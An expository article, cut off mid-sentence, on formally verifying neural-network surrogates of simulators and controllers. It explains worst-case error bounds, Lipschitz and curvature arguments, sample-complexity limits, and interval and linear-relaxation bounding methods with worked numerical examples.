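# Formal verification of neural-network surrogates with provable error bounds: what can be guaranteed and what cannot

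## What would it mean to prove that a network's error is small?

A neural-network surrogate is a neural network that stands in for another function, usually because that function takes too long to compute. The original function might be a simulation of fluid flow, a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every time step, or the solution of a differential equation. Engineers run the original a limited number of times and train the network on the recorded inputs and outputs. Formally verifying a surrogate means proving mathematically that its output stays within a stated distance of the original's for every input in a stated range.

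Surrogates are useful in tasks that need thousands or millions of evaluations, such as uncertainty analysis, experimental design and real-time control. *Mean–Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2026) gives a typical example. It uses a solver for a partial differential equation to compute the concentration of a substance at a given point from the location of its source. One run takes about 1.2 seconds, and judging a single candidate experiment takes 10,000 runs, or roughly 3.3 hours. The paper replaces the solver with a network that has four inputs and five hidden layers and runs about 100,000 times faster, which cuts the 3.3 hours to around a tenth of a second. Its evidence for the network's accuracy is a mean squared error near 10⁻⁶ on test data and a plot on which the solver's and the network's results look the same.

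That may well be enough for choosing an experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a surrogate "should not silently replace the original simulator", and recommends using the surrogate for broad search and the simulator for confirmation. A controller that must act within milliseconds has no time for confirmation, so its designers would like to know in advance how wrong the network can be.

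### The network and its two errors

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers, without loops. Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the result. The most common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output unit computes a weighted sum plus a constant and stops there. With two hidden layers the whole network is

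N(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where the matrices W hold the weights and the vectors b hold the biases. Such a function is continuous and piecewise linear: the input space divides into regions with flat boundaries, and on each region N is a linear function plus a constant. Training chooses the weights. Once it has finished they are fixed numbers, and N is as explicit as any formula in a textbook, only longer.

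Let f be the true function that the network N approximates, and let X be the domain, a bounded set of inputs such as a box that gives each input variable a lower and an upper limit. Accuracy is usually measured by the mean squared error, the average of (f(x) − N(x))² over a set of test inputs. The worst-case error is the largest value of |f(x) − N(x)| over all of X, and over all outputs if the network has several. Hornik (1991) explained in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* that the choice between the two depends on the use. The worst case matters when the network has to perform well on all inputs at once, and the average matters when the inputs are random and only average performance counts.

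A bound on the worst case also bounds the average, since an error that never exceeds ε has a mean square of at most ε². But a small mean squared error does not guarantee a small worst-case error. The concentration surrogate, for example, has a mean squared error of 10⁻⁶. A network would have the same mean squared error if it were wrong by 1 in a box filling a millionth of the domain's volume and exact everywhere else. In four dimensions, each side of that box could be about 3% of the domain's width. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output cannot jump at the edge of the box, but a bump with steep sides comes close. The mean squared error does not rule out such a bump in this surrogate, although nothing suggests that it has one.

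The problem also occurs in practice. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec et al., 2025) reports one network with a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data, yet verification found inputs where its error exceeded 0.1.

Whether a small bad region matters depends on how the surrogate is used. *Verification of Neural Network Surrogates*, by Haddad, Bynum and colleagues, considers surrogates inside larger optimisation problems, such as reactor design. An optimiser moves towards the inputs with the best predicted results rather than sampling at random, so it can be drawn to a small region where the surrogate's predictions are too favourable. In control, a worst-case bound lets engineers treat the surrogate's error as a bounded disturbance. If |f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε throughout the domain, then every trajectory of the true system that stays inside the domain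 is also a trajectory of the system N(x) + d for some disturbance d no larger than ε. Engineers can therefore use existing methods for designing controllers that tolerate bounded disturbances, and a guarantee they prove for the surrogate with its disturbance carries over to the real system.

### A small example

Let the true function be f(x) = x² on the domain [0, 1], and let the surrogate be

N(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5).

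This network has one hidden layer of two units. Below x = 0.5, the second unit outputs zero and N(x) = 0.5x. Above 0.5, both units are active and N(x) = 1.5x − 0.5. The graph is two straight segments that meet at x = 0.5 in a kink, where the slope changes abruptly.

| x | f(x) | N(x) | N(x) − f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
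| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Algebra proves that the worst-case error is 1/16, although testing only at 0, 0.5 and 1 would show no error. On the left half, the difference is 0.5x − x² = x(0.5 − x). The two factors are non-negative and add up to 0.5, so their product is largest when they are equal, which gives a maximum of 0.25 × 0.25 = 1/16 at x = 0.25. On the right half, the difference is (x − 0.5)(1 − x), and the same argument gives 1/16 at x = 0.75. The mean squared error over the interval is 1/480, or about 0.002.

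The network comes from a construction in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016), which joins 2ᵐ + 1 evenly spaced points on the curve x² with straight lines and shows that the worst-case error is 2⁻²ᵐ⁻². With m = 1, there are three points and the error is 2⁻⁴ = 1/16.

The restriction to [0, 1] is essential. At x = 2 the network gives 2.5 where the true value is 4, and the error keeps growing as x increases because the network's output grows only linearly while the true value grows quadratically.

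### The claim, and what counts as settling it

The claim to prove has the form

for all x in X, |f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance, the error that one wants to show the network never exceeds. The claim is false if even one x in X has an error above ε, and such an x is a counterexample. In the example with ε = 0.05, the input x = 0.25 is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by computing two numbers. With ε = 0.07 the claim is true. A number that someone has proved to be at least as large as the worst-case error is a certified bound. The best possible one here is 0.0625. A certified bound of 0.07 would be slightly loose, and one of 10 would be correct and useless.

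Mathiesen and colleagues set up the proof as a search for a counterexample. If an exhaustive search finds none, the claim holds. An interval contains infinitely many points, so a program cannot search it exhaustively by trying inputs one at a time. It has to check whole regions at once, and most of the technical work in the field goes into doing this efficiently.

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false bound, and complete if, given enough time, it either proves a true claim or finds a counterexample to a false one. Soundness alone doesn't make a method useful, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Many useful methods are sound but incomplete because they slightly overestimate the error. Suppose a method can establish only that the error in the example is below 0.08. It then cannot certify the tolerance 0.07, although the claim is true. It may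 flag x = 0.25 as a possible counterexample because its bound there is 0.08, but evaluating f and N at that point gives an error of 0.0625, so the flag is a false alarm. Mathiesen and colleagues check every possible counterexample against the true function in this way, and after a false alarm they divide the region and try again on the smaller pieces.

A verifier based on a sound algorithm can still have bugs in its code. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, includes a benchmark for finding such bugs, called SoundnessBench. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in the benchmark has a counterexample, and some were planted where standard gradient-based searches have trouble finding them. A verifier that reports a proof on any of these problems is therefore probably faulty. The benchmark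 exists because the right answer to most hard problems is unknown. If no program finds a counterexample, there may be none, or all the programs may have missed it.

### A good network exists, but is it this one?

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that an accurate network exists, but it does not bound the error of a particular network. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved the version that covers ReLU in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*. They showed that networks with a single hidden layer can approximate every continuous function f on a closed and bounded domain to within any worst-case error ε > 0 if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial. Hornik's 1991 result required a bounded activation, which excludes ReLU.

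A surrogate's user has the quantifiers the other way round, because the network is already fixed and the question is how large its error is. In the example, subtracting 1/32 from the output of N changes the range of its difference from x² from [0, 1/16] to [−1/32, 1/32], which halves the worst-case error. A better network of the same size therefore exists, but that doesn't reduce the error of N for anyone who has deployed it. More training on the points 0, 0.5 and 1 wouldn't lead to the better network either, since N is exact at all three points and the better network is off by 1/32 at each.

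Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the theorem does not determine how large the network must be, what its weights are, or how an algorithm would find them. Leshno and colleagues acknowledged that their paper "does not concern learning".

Yarotsky later proved that, for functions of d inputs whose derivatives up to order n are at most 1, a ReLU network with ε^(−d/n) weights, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, can reach a worst-case error of ε. With four inputs and two derivatives, making the error ten times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as many weights. The theorem shows that such weights exist, but training may not find them. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) analyses the difference between the accuracy that networks of a given size can reach in principle and the accuracy that any method can reach from a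 limited number of samples.

Some theorems do cover the training process. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews results that jointly account for error from the limits of the network class, the finite sample and the imperfect optimiser. These results require a special architecture and a specified algorithm. For regression, they bound the squared error averaged over inputs and over the random draw of the training data, so a particular network could satisfy every assumption and still have a large error on some inputs.

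Verification after training avoids all this by taking the weights as given. The proof doesn't depend on how they were found, so a badly trained network just gets a large bound. Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, notes that poor optimisation during training affects the quality of the model but not the validity of the error bound.

### What is there to compare the network with?

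The network is known exactly, but the true function often isn't, and the kind of proof available depends on what is known about that function. *Guaranteed approximation error estimation of neural networks and model modification* (2022), an earlier paper on the worst-case error of a single trained network, used two methods, each for a different kind of prior information about the original system.

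The most convenient case is when f is given as a formula, or as a program whose steps one can analyse. A proof can use the formula to work out how much f bends within a region. Most of the systems that Mathiesen and colleagues verify are given this way, including equations for a water tank, a jet engine and a low-thrust spacecraft. If one can only run the program, one learns only the values of f at the inputs one chooses. Bemporad uses such values in a global search for the largest error, which gives a guaranteed bound only if the search finds the maximum.

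The true function can also be another network, as in compression, where a small network replaces a large one. Mathiesen and colleagues compared a network of 66,947 parameters with the 4.2-million-parameter network it was trained to imitate. Both networks are known explicitly, and the difficulty in bounding the error is their size.

Sometimes f(x) is the answer to an optimisation problem that x specifies. In model predictive control, a controller repeatedly computes the best sequence of actions from the current state and carries out the first. In AC optimal power flow, a grid operator looks for generator settings that meet demand without breaking the grid's limits. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained surrogates for grids of 57 to 793 buses (connection points) and verified how far the predictions could violate those limits in the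 worst case. The size of this violation is different from the distance to the optimal answer, and may matter more to a grid operator.

If f is the unknown solution of a differential equation, the only values of f available for comparison may be those that the boundary conditions fix. One can still substitute N into the equation and compute the residual, which is the difference between the two sides. Physics-informed neural networks are trained to make this residual small. A small residual is evidence of a small error only if a further theorem about the equation relates the two.

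Finally, f may be known only from samples. Suppose we know its values only at 0, 0.5 and 1, and they match N exactly. The true function could be x², with a worst-case error of 1/16. It could also be N itself, with an error of zero, or a function with a spike of height 1,000 at x = 0.3. All three fit the data, so no finite bound follows from the data alone. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) handles this case by assuming that f belongs to a stated class of functions, in particular that it has a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast its output can change. The resulting bound is guaranteed only if that assumption is true, and the samples cannot prove it, though they may contradict it.

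## What must be known about the true function?

No finite set of samples can rule out a hidden bump like the spike of height 1,000 described earlier. Let f be any function that fits the data. Pick an input c that nobody has sampled, and let w be smaller than the distance from c to the nearest sample. The function

f(x) + h · max(0, 1 − |x − c|/w)

agrees with f at every sample, because the added term is zero at a distance of w or more from c. At c it exceeds f by h, and h can be any number.

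The argument works for any finite number of samples, however they were chosen and whether they were used for training or testing. Assuming that the true function is continuous, or even that it has derivatives of every order, doesn't help, because the added bump can have these properties too. The samples prove only that the worst-case error is at least as large as the largest error among them.

But a tall bump in a narrow gap must be steep. The one above climbs by h over a distance w, so its slope is h/w. A limit on how steep f can be therefore also limits the height of any bump the samples might have missed.

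### What a limit on the slope buys

Let K_f be a Lipschitz constant of the true function, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K_f·|x − y| for all inputs x and y in the domain, and let K_N be one for the network. Suppose that every input lies within a distance r of some sample. Take any input x and call its nearest sample s. On the way from s to x, f changes by at most K_f·r and N by at most K_N·r. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, so

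|f(x) − N(x)| ≤ |f(s) − N(s)| + (K_f + K_N)·r.

The worst-case error is therefore at most the largest sampled error plus (K_f + K_N)·r. This proves a bound over infinitely many inputs from finitely many evaluations, and the only assumption about f is its Lipschitz constant.

In the running example, the two-unit network approximates f(x) = x² on [0, 1], with samples at 0, 0.5 and 1. The error is zero at all three samples, and r is 0.25. The slope of x² is at most 2 and the network's is at most 1.5, so the certified bound is (2 + 1.5) × 0.25 = 0.875. This is fourteen times the true worst-case error of 0.0625.

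Most of that looseness comes from adding the two constants. The network follows f, so their slopes largely cancel, and the slope of the difference f − N is never steeper than 0.5. This gives a bound of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The same information cannot guarantee a smaller bound, because the error could rise from zero at one sample with slope 0.5, reach 0.125 at the midpoint, and fall back to zero at the next sample.

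Better training can't remove the looseness of the sum. As N approaches f, K_N approaches K_f and the slack approaches 2K_f·r, so even a perfect surrogate gets a poor certificate if the samples are far apart. Only adding samples reduces this slack. In the example, certifying the tolerance 0.07 takes 234 evenly spaced samples with the constant 3.5 and 34 with the constant 0.5.

In one dimension, a slack of 0.001 with constant 3.5 requires r = 0.001/3.5, which takes only about 1,750 samples on an interval of length 1. In d dimensions it takes about 1,750^d samples on a unit box, if distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate. Straight-line distance requires more, since the corners of a cell are further from its centre. The concentration solver described earlier has four inputs and needs about 1.2 seconds per run. If its constants were the same, a slack of 0.001 would need 9.4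 trillion runs, which would take around 360,000 years. A slack of 0.1 would need 18 samples per axis, or about 105,000 runs, which would take 35 hours. Covering a domain with samples is therefore realistic for rough guarantees on a few inputs, but infeasible for tight guarantees on many.

### What a limit on the curvature adds

With a bound on the second derivative, the slack shrinks faster as samples get closer together than it does with a Lipschitz bound. If the second derivative of the error f − N is at most M in absolute value between two neighbouring samples a distance 2r apart, then the error differs from the straight line joining its two sampled values by at most M·r²/2. Halving r therefore divides the slack by four instead of two.

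In the example, N is a straight line between neighbouring samples and x² has second derivative 2, so M = 2. The slack is 2 × 0.25²/2 = 0.0625, which equals the worst-case error. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* extends this bound to polynomial pieces and notes that it is tight when the highest derivative involved is constant, as it is for x².

The table shows what each kind of knowledge gives in the example and how many samples a slack of 0.001 would require for one input and for four inputs with the same constants.

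| What one knows | Certified bound from 3 samples | Samples for slack 0.001, one input | Samples, four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled values only | none | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| K_f = 2 and K_N = 1.5 | 0.875 | 1,750 | 9.4 trillion |
| f − N has constant 0.5 | 0.125 | 250 | 3.9 billion |
| f − N has second derivative at most 2 between samples | 0.0625 | 17 | 1.2 million |

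The number of runs in the last row still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but 1.2 million runs of the concentration solver would take about 16 days instead of 360,000 years. Unlike the Lipschitz rows, this row requires the error to have no kinks between samples, and a ReLU network usually has many. The network in the example has only one, which is at a sample point. A network with smooth activation functions adds no kinks to the error.

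This quadratic behaviour also appears in derivative-free optimisation, which minimises functions known only through simulation runs. Researchers there call a local model fully linear if, within a radius Δ, its error is at most a constant times Δ² and the error of its gradient is at most a constant times Δ. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, studied neural models fitted to the points an optimiser had visited and found that the models' error did not vanish as the region shrank. This agrees with the formulas above, in which a smaller r reduces the slack but not the errors at the samples.

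### Could cleverer sampling avoid the cost?

An even grid uses as many samples on the simple parts of a function as on the complicated ones. Even so, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) proved in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* that choosing each new sample based on the previous ones can't greatly reduce the number needed if all one knows about f is that it is a ReLU network of a certain size.

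Suppose that f could be any ReLU network with d inputs, L layers (at least three) of at most 3d units each, and no weight or bias larger than c in absolute value. If an algorithm can reconstruct every such f to within a worst-case error ε from m samples, then

m ≥ (Ω / 32d)^d · ε^(−d), where Ω = c^L · (3d)^(L−1) / 48.

Other ways of limiting the weights change Ω but not the exponent d. Halving ε multiplies the required number of samples by 2^d, which is 32,768 for 15 inputs.

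The proof repeats the bump argument with bumps built from ReLU units. The function ReLU(t + 1) − 2ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − 1) is a tent that peaks at 1 when t = 0 and is zero outside [−1, 1]. Summing one tent for each of the d inputs, subtracting d − 1 and applying another ReLU gives a function that is zero unless every tent is positive, so it is a bump confined to a small box. The tents take three units per input.

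If we divide the domain into more small boxes than there are samples, at least one box contains no sample. A network that is zero except for a bump in that box returns zero at every sample, as does the network that is zero everywhere. The algorithm gets the same data from both, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong by at least half the bump's height for one of them. The limit on the weights also limits steepness, so bumps in smaller boxes must be lower. But each extra layer can multiply the height by up to roughly 3d·c, which is why c^L and (3d)^(L−1) appear in the formula.

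Choosing samples adaptively doesn't help, because as long as every sampled value is zero, the algorithm has no information that would lead it to the right box. Choosing them randomly doesn't help either, because at least half of the bumps on a suitable grid contain none of the samples.

Berner and colleagues work out the case ε = 1/1024, for which the formula simplifies to m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2)). With 15 inputs (d = 15), weights up to 2 (c = 2) and seven layers (L = 7), this is about 10^160 samples, far more than anyone could collect. If only the average squared error had to be small, a number of samples polynomial in d would be enough.

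The theorem is about learning f, but the same bumps also limit how well a finished surrogate can be checked. Suppose the surrogate is zero everywhere and all m samples of f return zero. A certified error bound must hold for every f that fits these data, including one with a bump in a box with no samples, so the bound can't be smaller than the height of that bump.

Berner and colleagues also proved that C^d · ε^(−d) samples are always enough, for some constant C. Their proof shows that every network in the class has a bounded Lipschitz constant and then uses the nearest sample's value as the prediction. This crude method already has the right dependence on ε, so the Lipschitz argument is not why the number of samples grows exponentially with d. The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart, and they suspect that neither is optimal.

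The most useful way to avoid the theorem's limit is to know more about f. If f is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in one variable, the three samples at 0, 0.5 and 1 determine it, so one can compute the error of any surrogate exactly. Similar results hold for polynomials in many variables with few non-zero coefficients. Another way is to have access to something other than samples. When a small network replaces a large one whose weights are available, a proof can use those weights, and the theorem does not apply.

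The theorem also applies only to the hardest function in the class, and it is not known whether typical functions are as hard. For modest networks and loose tolerances, its sample requirement can be trivial. With four inputs, three layers, weights up to 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires less than one sample.

### The network's constant can be computed, at a price

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, but that nobody knows its value after training. Because the weights are fixed, one can at least bound it.

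The simplest Lipschitz bound for the network is the product of its weight matrices' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector, so multiplying by the matrix stretches the difference between two inputs by at most that factor. ReLU never increases a difference. In the example, the norms are √2 and √1.25, so the bound is 1.58, while the true value is 1.5.

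The product assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction the previous layer stretched most, and that no unit is ever switched off. The overestimate compounds with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, generated a random network of 30 layers with 128 units each, for which the product is 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The norm of the network's gradient at the centre of the region they studied was 0.0015. The gradient norm at one point is only a lower limit on the constant, so the true value for a large region could be much higher, but a bound in the tens of billions is too loose to be useful for certification.

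Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for very simple networks, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) considered a single hidden layer with no biases and every output weight equal to 1, so that the network is a sum of terms ReLU(a·x), one for each weight vector a. Its Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that can be made by summing a subset of the weight vectors, and a network with 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. They proved that deciding whether this length reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. For any fixed number of inputs, an exact polynomial-time algorithm exists, but the power of the polynomial grows with the number of inputs, and they showed that this growth is unavoidable under standard assumptions. The exact constant may well be feasible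 to compute, then, for a surrogate with two or three inputs and one hidden layer.

Semidefinite methods give a bound between the crude product and the exact value. If a ReLU unit's input changes by v, its output changes by some p between 0 and v, so p(v − p) ≥ 0 for every unit. The method looks for non-negative multiples of these inequalities whose sum proves the bound.

In the example, let the network's input change by a, and let the outputs of its two hidden units change by p and q. The network's output changes by 0.5p + q. Expanding the brackets confirms that

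2.25a² − (0.5p + q)² = 1.5p(a − p) + 3q(a − q) + 0.75(a − p)² + 1.5(a − q)² + 0.5(p − q)².

The first two terms on the right are non-negative because of the fact about ReLU, and the other three are squares. So (0.5p + q)² ≤ 2.25a², which means the output changes by at most 1.5 times as much as the input. In this example the method finds the exact constant. For larger networks, a solver searches for multipliers like the 1.5 and 3 used here, under the condition that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. In general it finds a good upper bound rather than the exact constant.

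LipSDP, the 2019 method that introduced this approach, uses one large matrix for the whole network, and the computation it needs grows steeply with depth. ECLipsE, by Xu and Sivaranjani, instead uses a sequence of small matrices, one layer at a time, so computation grows only linearly with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), by other researchers, reports bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's and memory use that does not grow with depth.

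ECLipsE-Gen-Local also takes the input region into account. If a ReLU unit's input stays positive throughout the region, its slope is exactly 1, and if the input stays negative, the slope is exactly 0. On [0, 0.4] the second unit of the example network is always off, so the constant drops from 1.5 to 0.5. For the 30-layer network, the bounds fell by many orders of magnitude as the region shrank. The most accurate variant's bound dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25, and in small enough regions it came close to the gradient norm at the centre.

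A surrogate's domain is usually large, and Xu and Sivaranjani advise that over large regions the local bound on the Lipschitz constant is close to the global one and not worth the extra computation. One can split the domain into small regions and bound the constant on each, but splitting a five-dimensional box of width 2 into cubes of width 2/25 produces almost ten million cubes.

Evaluating the network's gradient at many inputs and taking the largest value does not give a guaranteed bound on how steep the network is, because it can be steeper between the samples. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that CLEVER, which extrapolates statistically from sampled gradients, gives no formal certificate. It also reports that exact methods based on mixed-integer programming work only for small networks.

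### The true function's constant has to come from somewhere else

None of these methods applies to f unless f is itself a network. If f has a formula, one can differentiate it and bound the derivative, but using the formula more directly will usually do better than the Lipschitz bound. For a simulator that one can run but not analyse, K_f has to come from theory about the system, such as a physical limit on how fast a quantity can respond to its inputs. Often no such limit is available, and a function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant.

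The usual substitute is to estimate the Lipschitz constant from data, as the steepest slope between any two samples. This estimate can be too low but never too high. In the example, the samples of x² at 0, 0.5 and 1 have slopes of 0.5 and 1.5 between them, so the estimate is 1.5, while the true constant is 2. Estimating the constant of f − N is worse. The difference is zero at all three samples, so the estimated constant and the "certified" error bound are both zero, although the true error reaches 1/16.

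An estimate can be a sensible guess, and one can multiply it by a safety factor, but it remains a guess.

### Searching for the worst input

For functions that one can evaluate anywhere, Bemporad developed a method that reduces the worst-case error and tries to measure it. Training minimises a smooth approximation of the largest error over the current samples, which gradient-based optimisers can handle. A global search then looks for the input in the domain with the largest error. The algorithm adds the input it finds to the training data, retrains the network and repeats. At the end, it keeps the network whose largest detected error was smallest.

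This works well in practice. One test used a controller with four inputs: two state variables, a target and the previous control signal. Ordinary training on 100,000 random samples gave a network with a mean squared error of 0.0006 and a largest detected error of 0.399. The new method started with 1,000 samples, added up to 1,000 more through the search, and reduced the largest detected error to 0.065. The improvement came from choosing the samples. When Bemporad trained on the 100,000 random samples with the worst-case loss instead of the average, the largest error was still 0.398. The new method was slower, taking about 37 minutes compared with a little over one.

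Whether 0.065 is a certified bound depends on the search. Bemporad proves, as Proposition 3, that for any δ > 0 there is a number of search steps T after which the true worst-case error is at most the largest error found plus δ. The proof assumes that f and N have Lipschitz constants K_f and K_N. It uses the fact that the search, if run forever, comes arbitrarily close to every input, so it eventually evaluates a point within δ/(K_f + K_N) of the worst one. This is the same covering argument as earlier, but without a value for T.

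In the experiments, T was at most 2,000, which for four inputs is fewer than seven points per axis. The controller's domain measures 6 × 6 × 2 × 5, and a comparison of volumes shows that any 2,000 points leave some input at least 0.32 away from the nearest one. The controller may not change its signal by more than 0.5 per step. Wherever that limit is active, its output is the previous signal plus or minus 0.5, so its slope with respect to the previous signal is 1. The surrogate has the same limit built in, so each Lipschitz constant is at least 1. The slack the proof would allow after 2,000 evaluations is then at least 0.64, about ten times the reported error. Reducing the slack to 0.01 would require at least 36 billion evaluations.

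So 0.065 is the largest error that a good search found, and it isn't a proven bound. It is probably close to the true maximum, since the search concentrates on promising areas and the error may vary much less than the summed constants allow. Bemporad acknowledges that global optimisation scales poorly with dimension, which may limit the method to small problems.

### Bounds that grow with the distance to the data

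A single error bound for the whole domain is needlessly loose for most inputs if most of them lie close to a sample. The covering argument also works for each input separately, using that input's distance to the nearest sample instead of the largest such distance in the domain. If f and N both have the Lipschitz constant K and N matches the samples, the error at x is at most 2K times the distance from x to the nearest sample, plus an allowance for noise in the data. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* starts from this bound.

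K-DAREK, the method in that paper, limits the network's Lipschitz constant during training, so it does not have to compute the constant. Each input first passes through its own small ReLU network. After every training step, the algorithm rescales any weight matrix whose spectral norm exceeds a chosen limit. Splines, which are curves pieced together from polynomials and anchored here at selected training points, then turn the results into the output. The error bound for the ReLU networks grows in proportion to the distance from the nearest anchor. The method multiplies this bound by the splines' Lipschitz constant and adds the splines' own error, including the errors measured at the anchors. In a test on 10cos(x), the average bound was about 10 with the rescaling and about 2,400 without it.

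This handles K_N, but the constant of the true function is still an assumption. In practice it is estimated from the training data, and the experiments show how much depends on that estimate.

In one experiment, the true function had a bump of height 10 in the middle of the domain, and the training data had no samples between −3 and 3. The experiment used five different functions underneath the bump. K-DAREK's bounds contained the true function at every test point in the gap all five times, with average widths between 7 and 37. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that reports a margin of uncertainty with each prediction, did so four times out of five, with margins averaging between 0.6 and 2.5. Two other neural methods missed the true function at more than half of the test points in the gap.

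The result is less reassuring than it looks, because the samples captured part of the bump. The bump follows 10·exp(−x²/8), and its sides extend well past the edges of the gap. Its steepest slope is 3.0, at a distance of 2 from the centre, and the slope is still 2.4 at a distance of 3, where the samples begin. The training data therefore included most of the steepness that the estimate needed. A bump of the same height but a quarter as wide would have been four times as steep and would have barely affected the samples. On a flat background, the estimated constant and the bound would then both have been close to zero.

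When K-DAREK predicted the position of faces in real photographs, some true positions also fell outside its bounds. The K-DAREK paper attributes this partly to mislabelled images and partly to an estimated constant that was smaller than the function's real local variation.

They also measured the effect by lowering the constant for 10cos(x) with added noise. With the full estimate, 1.5% of test points fell outside the bounds, which they attribute to the noise. With half the estimate, 6.6% fell outside, and with a tenth of it, 44.5%. The typical prediction error stayed at 0.58 throughout, so accuracy on test data could not be used to detect that the constant was too small.

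## How can a network's output be bounded over a whole region?

Bounding a network's output directly is often more useful than bounding its Lipschitz constant. A direct bound consists of two numbers that enclose every value the network takes on a given box of inputs. It depends only on the weights, not on the true function. Methods that compare a network with a true function build on these bounds.

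### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network's computation with an interval. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and the negation of [a, b] is [−b, −a]. ReLU never decreases, so it turns [a, b] into [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]. The method applies these rules layer by layer, from the input box to the output. It takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice, and it is sound because the interval from each rule contains every result the operation could produce.

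Consider the small network

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

on [0, 1]. The first term lies in [0, 1]. The input of the second unit lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so its output lies in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting gives [0 − 0.5, 1 − 0] = [−0.5, 1]. The true range is [0, 0.5], because g rises from 0 to 0.5 on the left half of the domain and then stays at 0.5.

The bounds are three times too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, although both contain the same x. An output of 1 would require x = 1 in the first term and x ≤ 0.5 in the second. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) give the simplest example of this problem in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic bounds x − x by [−1, 1], although x − x is always 0.

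Smaller boxes reduce the error. On a box of width w to the right of 0.5, where g is exactly 0.5, the interval bounds are [0.5 − w, 0.5 + w]. It therefore takes 500 boxes to come within 0.001 of the true value on the right half of the domain, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The bounds also loosen with depth. A layer that rotates two values by 45 degrees changes no distances, but the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original, so ten such layers widen the bounds 32-fold.

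### Linear relaxation

The bounds improve if each unit's output stays tied to the input x. Suppose that a ReLU unit has input z, which lies between l and u, and output y. If l ≥ 0, then y = z exactly, and if u ≤ 0, then y = 0. Only when l is negative and u is positive does the unit have a kink inside the region. Such a unit is unstable, and two lines enclose it:

αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

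The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through its corner.

CROWN (2018) uses these lines to work backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each unit that has a negative coefficient with its lower line, which gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating this for each layer leaves a linear function of the network's inputs. Setting each input to its upper end if its coefficient is positive, and to its lower end otherwise, gives the maximum of that function over a box. The limits l and u for the hidden units come from the same procedure, applied to each layer in turn.

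In the example, the first unit's input is never negative on [0, 1], so its output is exactly x. The second unit has l = −0.5 and u = 0.5. Its upper line is x/2 and its lower line is α(x − 0.5). This gives

x − x/2 ≤ g(x) ≤ x − α(x − 0.5).

The left side is at least 0. The right side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − α/2. With α = 1 the upper bound is 0.5, so linear relaxation recovers the exact range [0, 0.5]. With α = 0 the upper bound would be 1, no better than with intervals.

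CROWN picks each lower slope by a fixed rule, whereas α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the bound. Here the upper bound falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in α, so the steps move α towards 1. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time without losing soundness.

Even the best slopes don't always give the exact range. Let

h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x

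on [−1, 1], where the last term goes straight from the input to the output. This function is zero everywhere. Intervals give [−2, 2]. The first unit's upper line is (x + 1)/2 and the second unit's lower line is −αx, so the upper bound on h is 0.5 + (α − 0.5)x. The best choice is α = 0.5, which gives 0.5, and by symmetry the lower bound is −0.5. The problem is at x = 0, where the lines allow the first unit to output 0.5 while the second outputs 0. In the real network both output 0.

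### Exact methods

An exact method has to take account of the fact that each unstable unit is either on or off. One way is to give the unit a variable a that can be only 0 or 1, and to require

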